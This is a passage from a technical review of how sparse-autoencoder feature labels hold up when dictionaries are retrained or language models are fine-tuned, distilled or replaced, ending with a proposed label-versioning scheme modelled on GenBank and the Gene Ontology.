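**Archetypal SAEs**, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each decoder vector to be, or stay close to, a weighted average of typical activations. These typical activations are the centres of clusters in the data. Fel and colleagues reported that this made the dictionaries much more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the runs in that comparison all started from the same cluster centres. Their decoder vectors were identical before training began, so agreement at the end didn't show that the runs had converged. Brzozowski and Chung separated the two explanations on Pythia-160M:

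| SAE | Distance between two runs (lower is more similar) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 91% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. Runs of archetypal SAEs with different random starts did converge, but only about half as fast as runs of ordinary SAEs.

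They also found a problem with the measurement. If all the activations are far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two vectors near them will have a high cosine similarity, just as two stars in a distant galaxy appear close together from Earth. The average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean activation and almost zero afterwards.

The objection is convincing for the cases tested, but these covered only one layer of one language model, pictures of rabbits, and one choice of training settings. A shared start may still be useful to a catalogue, because if the new SAE starts from the old decoder vectors, more features should keep their place and more labels should be reusable. But that stability would no longer be evidence that the features reflect something in the language model.

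### Which labels could move to a new dictionary

Machine-written labels are usually not worth carrying over to a retrained autoencoder, because writing new ones for 16,384 features would cost about $3 at Paulo and colleagues' 2024 prices. It makes more sense to carry over labels that took work, such as those a specialist wrote, those that survived a search for counterexamples, and those that a published circuit depends on.

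A decoder cosine of 0.7 is enough to suggest a candidate, but not to transfer a label automatically. Li's cheaper test compares what two features add to the activations, without running the rest of the model:

mismatch = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the firing similarity, and r is the new feature's overall strength divided by the old one's. Li used a limit of 0.25. With that limit, this test predicted the result of the full causal test correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting, although Li added it after seeing the main results. Here is how it handles some of the cases above:

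| Case | c | ρ | r | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely matching direction, identical firing | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | Fail |
| Very similar direction and firing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | Pass |
| One half of an even split | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Feature that lost 10% to absorption | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Pass |

A pair must have a decoder cosine of at least about 0.87 to pass, so the test is much stricter than the usual threshold. The test requires running both SAEs on the same text, which adds little work for a catalogue that already has to produce new dashboards.

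The absorption case passes even though the feature no longer fires on "lion", so a good match isn't enough, and the old label needs to be tested again on the new feature. The test should include passages on which the old feature fired, to reveal absorption, and near misses, to reveal a label that is now too broad. People who use the label for steering should also repeat Li's full test by removing each feature and comparing the outputs.

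We don't know how often labels would pass all these checks. Li wanted to find out whether features that passed the causal test also kept their names, but could name too few features from the available image annotations to answer the question. For language models, researchers could score old labels on matched features with the detection test that catalogues already use. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would cost about $100 at 2024 prices.

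Labels are most likely to survive retraining when their features reappear across seeds, and a catalogue's maintainers can identify these features before they replace a dictionary. In Brzozowski and Chung's aligned-training experiments, a run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, ten extra runs would take a little over two hours and give a rough stability estimate for every feature, although such short runs would probably make some features look less stable than they are.

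## Whether labels survive a change in the language model

A label can also go out of date when the language model changes, even if the autoencoder stays the same. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower set of texts. They turn base models, which only continue text, into instruct or chat models, which answer requests. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Eventually they replace the model with a new generation.

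Fine-tuning, instruct training and distillation usually leave the size of the activations unchanged, so the old SAE still runs. Three tests help show whether its labels still apply:

- **Reconstruction:** does the SAE rebuild the new model's activations about as well as the old model's?
- **Firing:** does the feature fire on the same text in both models?
- **Steering:** does adding the feature's decoder vector change both models' output in the same way?

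Reconstruction quality is a property of the whole dictionary, so it can't show whether any one label is right. That depends on when the feature fires, if the label describes inputs, or on what steering with the feature does, if the label describes effects.

A feature can fail the firing test and still keep its meaning. For example, a feature labelled "an apology is about to follow" might fire after a rude request in an instruct model, which is about to apologise, but not in a base model, which continues with more rudeness. The label would be right in both models. But fine-tuning could also have changed what the model uses the direction for. Telling these cases apart requires collecting new examples from the fine-tuned model and testing the label on them.

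### From base to instruct

The first careful test was encouraging. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its instruct version, both at layer 16. They then ran the instruct model, replacing its activations with each SAE's reconstructions. The base SAE preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well as the instruct SAE did, though it used more active features. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The first-generation Gemma 2B did not, apparently because instruct training had changed its weights more than usual.

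The SAEs reconstructed unusually large activations very badly, so the main results left them out. These were fewer than 1% of activations, mostly on the start-of-text marker and line breaks. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the poor reconstruction, compared with 800 million tokens for training a new SAE. But the extra training produces a new dictionary, and Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether its features were still interpretable.

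Their main measure was also lenient, as they acknowledged. It sets the untouched model's loss at 100% and the loss with the activation set to zero at 0%. For Mistral's instruct model, those losses were 1.70 and 10.37, so an SAE that raised the loss to 2.00, a large increase for a language model, would still score 97%.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the reconstruction test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations made the base SAEs' reconstructions about 5% worse, and switching from the base model to the chat model made them only another 2% to 3% worse. So a catalogue built from web text may describe conversations less well even if the model stays the same. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models'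 training data.

They then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well, but with quite different features. The overlap, meaning the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE keeps 100 features per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them. Some turnover is normal, because a tiny change can push a feature from 100th place to 101st, but that probably doesn't explain why as few as 18 were shared.

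Galichin and colleagues conclude that the main effect of instruct training is to change when existing features fire, which they call "feature drift". In a case study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 most relevant features were the same in the base and chat models. Someone steering a chat model should therefore choose the feature by running the chat model, even if the dictionary came from the base model.

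### Further fine-tuning

The outcome varies even more when people fine-tune a model for a narrow task. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project from 2024, compared individual features in two such models:

| | Mistral-7B, tuned on maths | Gemma 2B, tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
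| Variance explained by the SAE, before and after | 0.68, 0.58 | 0.97, −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's firing in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Negative variance explained means that the SAE did worse than returning the average activation every time. Yet about 10% of the sampled Gemma features still had a firing correlation above 0.8. Some labels may therefore hold even when the dictionary as a whole has failed, although the researchers warn that these high correlations could be noise.

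Features that were dead in the base model also fired in the Python model. In the sample text, 48.1% of the Gemma SAE's features never fired in the base model, compared with 0.1% in the Python model. Among 100 newly active features that the researchers examined, the highest activation was 1.1. Rebuilding a catalogue on the Python model would therefore give nearly half the features their first examples, but most of those examples would probably be too weak to support a label.

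The project also reported that the features' effects on output tokens were 95% similar in the two Gemma models. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the same decoder vectors by each model's unembedding matrix, not by steering the models, so the result mainly showed that fine-tuning had barely changed that matrix. They pointed out this problem in a later edit.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four separate copies of Gemma 3 1B's instruct version and applied the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs made for the original. Three copies got 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-calling copy got 50. The table compares each copy with the original on new examples of its task, using the SAEs with 262,144 features:

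| Training task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

All the figures are average cosine similarities, either between the activations or between the lists of feature strengths.

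An activation can stay almost the same while the SAE features that fire on it change. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between them is 100/101, or about 0.99, because both have the same large first entry. An SAE can store that constant part in its offset, (10, 0, 0), and use one feature for each of the other two entries. The feature strengths then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is zero.

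Chopra used Neuronpedia's labels to categorise the features that had changed but did not test the labels on the fine-tuned models, so the categories are only as reliable as the original labels. Chopra's method takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gave 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Chopra concludes from these feature counts that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, but the counts reflect only the number of directions.

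Reasoning training can have a more concentrated effect on features. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked maths problems, and compared the model's features at layer 25 before and after. The 100 most affected features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most affected features to zero quickly reduced the model's maths scores, while zeroing random features did little harm.

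The researchers assumed that each feature kept its meaning after fine-tuning, and another of their results gives this some support. When they put worked solutions into the original model's prompt, without any training, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were the same as after fine-tuning. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't change what a direction represents. For these 57 features, fine-tuning may likewise have changed how often the model uses a concept without changing the concept itself, but the result doesn't support this for the other 43.

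Fine-tuning can also make an entire dictionary useless. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained an SAE on the original image encoder and applied it to fine-tuned versions:

| Version | Similarity to the original | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Share of original features kept |
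|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a model arranges a set of images relative to one another. It ignores rotation, so a model whose activations all rotated by 90 degrees could still score 1.00, although every decoder vector would point the wrong way. The low unexplained variance in the last row makes such a rotation unlikely there. But a third of the features changed, so a nearly perfect result on the first two measures doesn't make it safe to copy every label.

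Developers can limit drift during training. Morelli and colleagues propose a penalty for activating features that were inactive in the original model. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) use a frozen SAE to keep chosen features stable while a language model learns a series of tasks, so that it doesn't forget earlier ones. The same approach could protect labels that a safety monitor depends on.

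### Three hard cases

**Gemma Scope on Gemma 2's instruct models.** Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma Scope mainly on base models, and added instruct SAEs only for the 9B model. Anyone who steers the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope is therefore using base-model features. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest the dictionary will reconstruct the instruct model's activations fairly well. But a feature's examples come from running the base model on documents, so they may not show when the feature fires in a conversation.

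**Llama Scope on a DeepSeek distillation.** DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to make a reasoning model. Llama Scope's SAEs load for this model without an error because the model's activations still have 4,096 entries. But the distilled model writes long chains of reasoning, which are rare in the web text behind Llama Scope's pages. None of the studies above tested this pair, so a Llama Scope label is only a hypothesis about the distilled model. OpenMOSS has separate dictionaries for that model on Neuronpedia, and their labels are a better place to start.

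Google provides separate Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 4B. The example pair of features for NP-Feature-Compare comes from these two versions, but Lin and colleagues don't explain why the two features belong together.

Whether equal index numbers mean anything depends on how the two dictionaries came about:

- If people run one dictionary on two models, as in the Gemma 2 and DeepSeek cases, feature 500 is the same unit in both. Only its behaviour can differ.
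- If someone trained the two dictionaries independently, the number means nothing.
- If one dictionary started as a copy of the other, feature 500 had the same vectors in both at first, but further training may have separated them.

Gemma Scope 2 seems to be an example of copying. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the SAEs in its screenshots as "finetuned on" the instruct version of Gemma 3 270M, which suggests that they started from the base model's SAEs. If the 4B dictionaries were made the same way, the best first guess for a feature's counterpart in the other model is the feature with the same number, in a dictionary with the same layer, width and sparsity. A researcher can check this in seconds by comparing the two decoder vectors, and then run both models on the same text. The check is worth doing because the "average" feature became a LaTeX feature after further SAE training.

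### Crosscoders and their false differences

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by training a single one on both models. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. Each feature has one activation, f_j, but two decoder vectors:

base reconstruction = b_base + f₁ d₁(base) + f₂ d₂(base) + …

chat reconstruction = b_chat + f₁ d₁(chat) + f₂ d₂(chat) + …

If only the chat model uses a concept, the feature's base vector should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

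Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

A feature whose vectors are equally long in the base and chat models has a Δ of 0.5, and one with no base vector has a Δ of 1. Early crosscoders seemed to divide features neatly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups.

Much of that division came from the training method. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the original penalty, f_j × (base length + chat length), can make a shared feature look chat-only.

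**Complete shrinkage** reduces a weak base vector to zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. A base vector of length b adds (0.15 − b)² + λb to the loss. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at b = 0, because the penalty for any longer vector exceeds the gain in accuracy. The same calculation gives the chat vector a length of 0.8. The feature then has a Δ of 1, although the base model also uses the concept.

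**Latent decoupling** splits a shared concept into two features, one chat-only and one base-only. A single shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the two separate features always fire together, their total penalty is also 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

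To detect both problems, they calculated what multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature's chat vector best helps explain the base model's activations, then divided it by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models use it equally. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with the original penalty, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this check.

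BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, largely solved the problem. It doesn't penalise vector length directly, and splitting a concept between two features takes up two places instead of one. The researchers tested the result by adding features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, then running the chat model's remaining layers on them. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the older crosscoder, Δ didn't identify the important features.

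Many of the remaining chat-only features have clear meanings. Feature 2138 responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Ordinary web text doesn't contain these markers, so a dashboard made from web text would miss what these features mainly respond to.

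Even the corrected crosscoder can't show whether a feature of the chat model was absent from the base model. Both models share one activation per feature, so the crosscoder can't represent a direction that exists in both but fires on different text. Such a feature may look chat-only. Some of the "new" features that crosscoders find could therefore be the drifting features that Galichin and colleagues describe. "Chat-only" is still a reasonable description of how a crosscoder feature behaves.

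### New generations and other families

An old SAE usually can't run on a new generation of a model because the activations differ in size. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, for example, and Gemma 3 1B's have 1,152. Matching sizes can be worse, because the SAE then runs without an error. Llama-3.1-8B's and Mistral-7B's activations both have 4,096 entries, but the two models learned their directions separately, so an SAE trained on one returns meaningless numbers when run on the other.

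To compare models with different architectures, researchers have to learn a connection between them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained the first crosscoders on such models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to line up activations that covered the same words.

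They tested the connection by steering. First they found a direction that made Llama sycophantic, without using the crosscoder. They then picked the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to this direction and took a weighted average of the same features' Qwen vectors. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This is good evidence that at least some shared features have similar effects in both families, but because the test used a mixture of features, it doesn't check the label of any one of them.

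Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved some features for each model, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Each reserved feature can reconstruct only one model, so the fact that it is reserved is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. In an artificial dataset with known answers, this design found more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives.

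As an independent check, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each feature's vector, and had Claude judge whether the vector steered both models in the same way. The reserved features were harder to transfer than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. This supports the design, though a feature could also fail to transfer because the linear map was too simple.

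A second crosscoder, for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen3-8B, also has a Communist Party alignment feature on the DeepSeek side. The concept seems to have survived distillation. But the two features come from different crosscoders, so this doesn't show that a label for one would fit the other.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned map to transfer whole SAEs from one model to another. Starting from a transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. But features for meaning and features for text structure transfer noticeably differently, so a good average result wouldn't justify copying all the labels.

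*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) uses SAEs to match entries in different databases, proof languages and other formal systems. One language model reads both entries, and one SAE turns each into a list of features. For example, the method matches "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another, and 93% of the similarity comes from two features about railways and stations. The coordinates are shared between the texts, not between language models, so the method does not carry labels from one model to another. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but each model had its own SAE.

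In the paper, without a correction for how common each feature is, a "mathematical or programming notation" feature that fires on 99% of ordinary tokens was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches. A method that matches features across models by the texts they fire on could go wrong in the same way, because two features that are nearly always active will look similar whatever they represent.

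### When a label can move

The evidence supports different rules for different changes:

| Change | Can the old SAE run? | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning, with good reconstruction | Yes | Carry it over if the feature fires on the same text in both models |
| Base to instruct, or distillation | Usually | Re-test it on conversations or reasoning, whichever the new model will handle |
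| A new SAE that started as a copy of the old one | A new SAE replaces it | Try the same index first, then re-test |
| Heavy fine-tuning, with failed reconstruction | Yes, but its output is unreliable | Treat it as void unless that feature passes its own tests |
| New generation or another family | No, or only by coincidence of size | Treat it as void, and use its wording to search the new catalogue |

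Anyone who plans to steer with a feature should repeat the steering test after each of these changes. Researchers have run this test less often than the others.

Researchers haven't agreed on how similar the firing must be. A correlation of 0.9 would be a sensible strict limit, since most of the sampled features in the maths version of Mistral would pass, but at most about a tenth of those in the Python version of Gemma would. The old label may still be right for a feature below the limit, so the feature needs new examples and a new label score.

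If each new version also gets a new SAE, people should compare its features with the one that was first given the label, because two acceptable matches in a row can leave the label on a feature that has little to do with the original. Suppose feature A matches feature B with a decoder cosine of 0.8, and B matches feature C with 0.8. Each matched pair is about 37 degrees apart, so A and C could be about 74 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.28.

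## How to version a feature label

Anyone who re-tests a label after the SAE or the language model changes needs to know which label people used before and what it described, and the wording alone is not enough to tell. For example, Neuronpedia lists three undated labels for one feature of Gemma 2 9B's instruct version, including "citation references" and "names and identifiers associated with researchers".

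A label version is one exact wording together with everything that could have changed the wording or could make it false. Labels that differ in any of these are different versions, even if the words are the same. For example, if two explainers independently write "the token 'max'", the catalogue has two versions, and their agreement is some evidence that the label is right.

The table lists the parts of a label version. The values come from Neuronpedia's page for feature 2878 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, as it appeared in April 2026.

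| Part | Value for one label | What the page leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" | Whether anyone has edited it |
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B | The exact revision of the weights |
| Hook point and preprocessing | Residual stream after layer 20 | The software that ran the model, and its precision |
| SAE weights | Gemma Scope, layer 20, width 16k, average L0 of 71 | A checksum, a short code that changes if the file does |
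| Feature index | 2878 | Nothing |
| Sample text | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile | Which passages the explainer read |
| Explainer method and prompt | np_acts-logits-general | The prompt, though the method has its own page |
| Explainer model | gemini-2.0-flash | Which release of that model |
| Date | None | When the explainer wrote the label |
| Author | None | Who ran the explainer |

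The model, hook point, SAE and index determine how the feature behaves, and therefore whether the label is true. The sample text, method, prompt and explainer influence the label's wording. The date and author affect neither, but they help readers work out any other details that are missing.

Neuronpedia's pages give more of this information than most papers do, but not consistently. The page for *gemma-2-2b · 20-clt-hp*, a dictionary that researchers use to trace circuits, shows only "No Configuration Found" where the weights and hook point should be. For the newer of the two main explainer methods, the *np_acts-logits-general* page links to the exact line in a saved version of the code, so a reader can recover the prompt. For the older method, Neuronpedia gives only "default prompts from the main branch", which means whatever prompts the code contains at the moment.

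### New words, new examples or a new feature

The November 2025 refresh gave existing features new labels without retraining the SAEs, so every feature behaved as it had before. According to Neuronpedia, the refresh covered SAEs for five layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 9B instruct model, all at two widths. Together these SAEs have about 1.6 million features.

The refresh seems to have added labels without replacing any. An April 2025 copy of the Neuronpedia page for feature 9857 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has a single label, by GPT-4o mini. Later pages for four features in the refreshed dictionaries each have three labels, one each by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Four pages are a small sample out of 1.6 million.

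None of the three labels has a date. Neuronpedia's announcement mentions Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a suitable explainer, but neither Gemini model on these pages matches it exactly. A reader therefore can't tell whether the November refresh produced both new labels or only one.

A catalogue can also change which label it shows by default, as Lin did for attribution graphs in June 2025. Analysts saw different labels from then on, even if every older label stayed in the database, so a history of labels needs to include changes to the default.

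New sample text changes the evidence for a feature's label but leaves the feature itself the same. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia's dashboards have one set of top examples from chats and another from ordinary text. A label written from one set may fit the other badly, so it needs another test when the sample text changes.

Retraining produces a different feature, as the earlier comparisons between seeds showed. Software updates can make this hard to notice. Version 6 of SAELens came with a migration guide that describes two very different kinds of change:

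- The command for loading an SAE used to return the SAE, its settings and a list of feature frequencies. It now returns only the SAE. Old code still works but produces a warning, and the features are the same.
- For JumpReLU training, the default starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and the default bandwidth, which affects how easily the thresholds move during training, rose from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who retrains an SAE with an old script that relied on the defaults will get a different dictionary.

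A later release, SAELens 6.12.3 (September 2025), is harder to classify. It fixed how the library converts its older TopK SAEs when loading them. The saved weights did not change, but the activations users got from them may have. A label version therefore needs to include the software as well as the weights.

### A 2025 citation, read in 2026

Suppose a paper from June 2025 reports steering Gemma 2 2B with feature 502 of the dictionary 20-gemmascope-res-16k. It gives only the address and a label.

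A reader in 2026 can still find the feature. Neuronpedia's configuration for this dictionary includes the path to Google's weights, so the reader can load the SAE, run new sentences through it and repeat the steering. If the paper also gives the prompts and the steering strength, the reader can check its main result without relying on the label.

The label itself is harder to check. This layer was in the refresh, so the reader will probably find three labels where the researchers saw one. If the paper's wording matches the GPT-4o mini label, the reader can work out the explainer and the method. Several things would still be missing:

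- whether the researchers had other labels to choose from
- which passages GPT-4o mini read, and with which version of the prompt
- whether anyone had tested the label, since the pages for features 2878 and 9857 both have "No Scores" under it
- how the researchers found the feature in the first place

If the wording matches none of the labels, the reader can't tell whether the researchers paraphrased it, someone edited it or someone deleted it.

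The new labels could also make a sound paper look wrong. Feature 12494 is in the same dictionary as feature 502. GPT-4o mini's label for it on Neuronpedia is "specific references to historical figures or events", while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Code, database, or technical terms" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "roles and treatment contexts". A reader who remembered only the first label might think the feature had changed. The two newer labels also differ from each other, so the most recent label isn't necessarily the best.

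Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods describe different properties of a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) tested 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B. In roughly the last third of the model, which includes layer 20 of 26, features had little connection to the tokens that activated them and a much closer connection to the tokens they promoted. GPT-4o mini was given only activations, while the Gemini models were also given the ten tokens each feature promotes most. An old label for what activates feature 502 and a new one for what it promotes could therefore both be correct.

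A shortened address can also be ambiguous. "Feature 502 in layer 20 of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE" could refer to a feature in any of three models, because Neuronpedia uses the name 20-gemmascope-res-16k for each of them. Feature 502 in the 9B instruct model has the label "citation references", but feature 502 in the base 9B model, which shares the number only by coincidence, has a Neuronpedia label about "numerical data and measurements".

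The model names on that last page also help date its labels. One label comes from claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, so it can't be older than February 2025. The names "gpt-4o-mini" and "gemini-2.0-flash" contain no date, so they narrow down a label's age much less.

Papers that find features by searching their labels depend even more on the label version. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) used Neuronpedia's label search and steering tools on layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B instruct model, with 131,072 features per layer. The refresh later covered exactly those dictionaries. The paper's main experiment drew layers, feature numbers and strengths at random, so anyone with those values could repeat it. But the same label search could now return different features because the labels have changed. Search results can also change as labels are added to a catalogue. In January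 2026, Chanin and colleagues were still adding them for some Gemma Scope 2 models.

A few extra details in a paper would make its feature labels much easier to identify. *ConceptViz* (2025), which describes a visual tool for exploring features, names GPT-4o mini as the explainer and gives the source, number and length of the text samples. The refresh came two months later, but a reader can still tell which of the three labels on a page the tool used.

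### How GenBank numbers its versions

Lin and Bloom drew inspiration for Neuronpedia partly from biology's shared databases, and biologists have dealt with changing records for decades. GenBank, a public collection of genetic sequences, gives each record a permanent accession number, followed by a dot and a version number. The version number rises by one whenever the sequence changes, according to *Sequence Identifiers*, a guide from NCBI, the US centre that runs GenBank. Smaller edits get a date but no new version number.

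For example, the history of the reference sequence for human chromosome 1 had 30 dated entries between August 2002 and February 2014 but only 11 versions, from NC_000001.1 to NC_000001.11. Version 10 had nine entries over four years, all with the same sequence.

An accession number without a version always refers to the latest sequence. A 2005 citation of plain "NC_000001" therefore leads today's readers to a sequence that didn't exist then. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) tells authors to include the version number for this reason. A Neuronpedia address likewise leads to whatever labels the page has today.

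Old versions stay available. According to NCBI's *Sequence Revision History*, an outdated record carries a notice that a newer sequence has replaced it, with a link to that sequence, and the new record links back to the old one. A reader who follows a reference from an old paper can see which sequence the paper used and what has changed.

### How the Gene Ontology handles evidence and obsolete terms

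A label is more like a description of what a gene does than like a sequence. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for such descriptions. Each term has a permanent ID, and an annotation links one gene to one term.

Every Gene Ontology (GO) annotation has a code for the kind of evidence behind it. The *Guide to GO evidence codes* includes IDA, for a direct experiment such as seeing where in a cell a protein sits, and IMP, for a conclusion from what happens when the gene is altered. IEA marks an electronic annotation that nobody has reviewed by hand. According to EMBL-EBI, the European institute that maintains one of the main annotation databases, more than 99% of its annotations are electronic. Machines have also written nearly all the labels on Neuronpedia, but a biologist using GO can filter out the unreviewed annotations.

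The annotation files also record things that a feature page has no field for. In Gene Ontology's *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2* format, each line has a reference for its evidence and can include the word "NOT" to record that a gene doesn't do something. A feature catalogue could record failed tests the same way, for example that a "starts with L" feature doesn't fire on "lion". The format in Gene Ontology's *Gene Product Association Data (GPAD) files* has fields for the date and the group responsible, and its example header gives a permanent link to the vocabulary release that the file uses.

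Gene Ontology's *GO term elements* explains that when a term turns out to be wrong or badly defined, curators mark it as obsolete but keep its ID. They add the reason and, if possible, suggest replacements. One example, shown in the documentation of an INCATools ontology tool, is GO:0000005, "obsolete ribosomal chaperone activity". Curators retired it because it described a class of gene products and a biological process, when a term in that part of the vocabulary should describe a molecular function.

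OBO Foundry's *Principle* on the stability of meaning, which applies to a large group of biological vocabularies, requires a new ID when a changed definition would refer to different things. Correcting the grammar or adding examples doesn't require one. If researchers discover 2,000 more proteins that fit the definition of "phosphoprotein", the term keeps its ID. The rule also distinguishes exact replacements for a term from possible ones that a user should consider.

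That distinction determines what software can repair. In *GORULE violations assigned by TIGR*, one of the Gene Ontology's quality reports, a 2003 annotation of a plant gene used a term that later became obsolete, and a program repaired it automatically. In *GORULE violations assigned by GOC*, the program found no replacement for the obsolete term in several mouse annotations, so it reported an error rather than guessing.

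### Why a feature isn't like a gene

Saving a dictionary's weights matters more than saving any description of its features, because each feature exists only in that one trained dictionary. If the weights disappear, nobody can examine what a feature's label describes. By contrast, if GenBank loses a gene sequence or records it with an error, researchers can take another sample and sequence the gene again.

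This also changes what a version number can mean. The eleven versions of chromosome 1 are successive attempts to describe the same thing, and the later ones should be better. But an SAE's weights define feature 502 rather than measure it, so a retrained dictionary doesn't contain a corrected feature 502. Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes don't share one fixed set of features either. A unit in the retrained dictionary needs a new ID, because calling it "502.2" would suggest a continuity that doesn't exist.

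Biologists also have a good reason to copy annotations between species, because genes that descend from the same ancestral gene often have similar functions. Independently trained SAEs have no common ancestor. The nearest equivalent is an SAE that started as a copy of another, and even then a feature's label can become inaccurate.

Thousands of genes can share one Gene Ontology term, so curators can retire the term once and programs can update every annotation that uses it. But feature labels are free text, so a program would first have to identify "citation references" and "references to citations" as equivalent, and each would then need its own correction.

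Version numbers like GenBank's and evidence codes like the Gene Ontology's are still useful, but they need to apply to the feature's label. The feature itself should keep the same ID for as long as its weights exist.

### A minimal record for labels

The scheme below draws on the cases above, and no catalogue has adopted it. It has two parts because a bulk labelling run gives thousands of labels the same history.

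The batch record, which the catalogue stores once, holds the details common to the whole run: the model revision, the hook point and software, a checksum for the SAE, the sample text, the explainer method and model, the exact prompt and the date.

The label record holds only what is particular to one label:

- the feature's ID and a label number, which nobody ever reuses
- the exact wording
- the batch, or the person who wrote the label
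- the evidence for it
- its status (default, alternative or obsolete), with dates, a reason for any change and a link to any replacement

A paper could then cite "gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/2878, label 2", and a reader could look up everything else. Any change to a label's wording should get a new number, because even a small edit can change the label's score. The OBO Foundry, by contrast, lets each vocabulary's developers decide how to handle small edits.

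Five evidence codes would cover most labels:

| Code | What it would mean | Closest Gene Ontology code |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | A model wrote the label and nobody has tested it | IEA, electronic annotation |
| Scored | The label passed a named automatic test | IEA, with the quality check attached |
| Fired | Someone tested it on new text, including near misses | IDA, direct assay |
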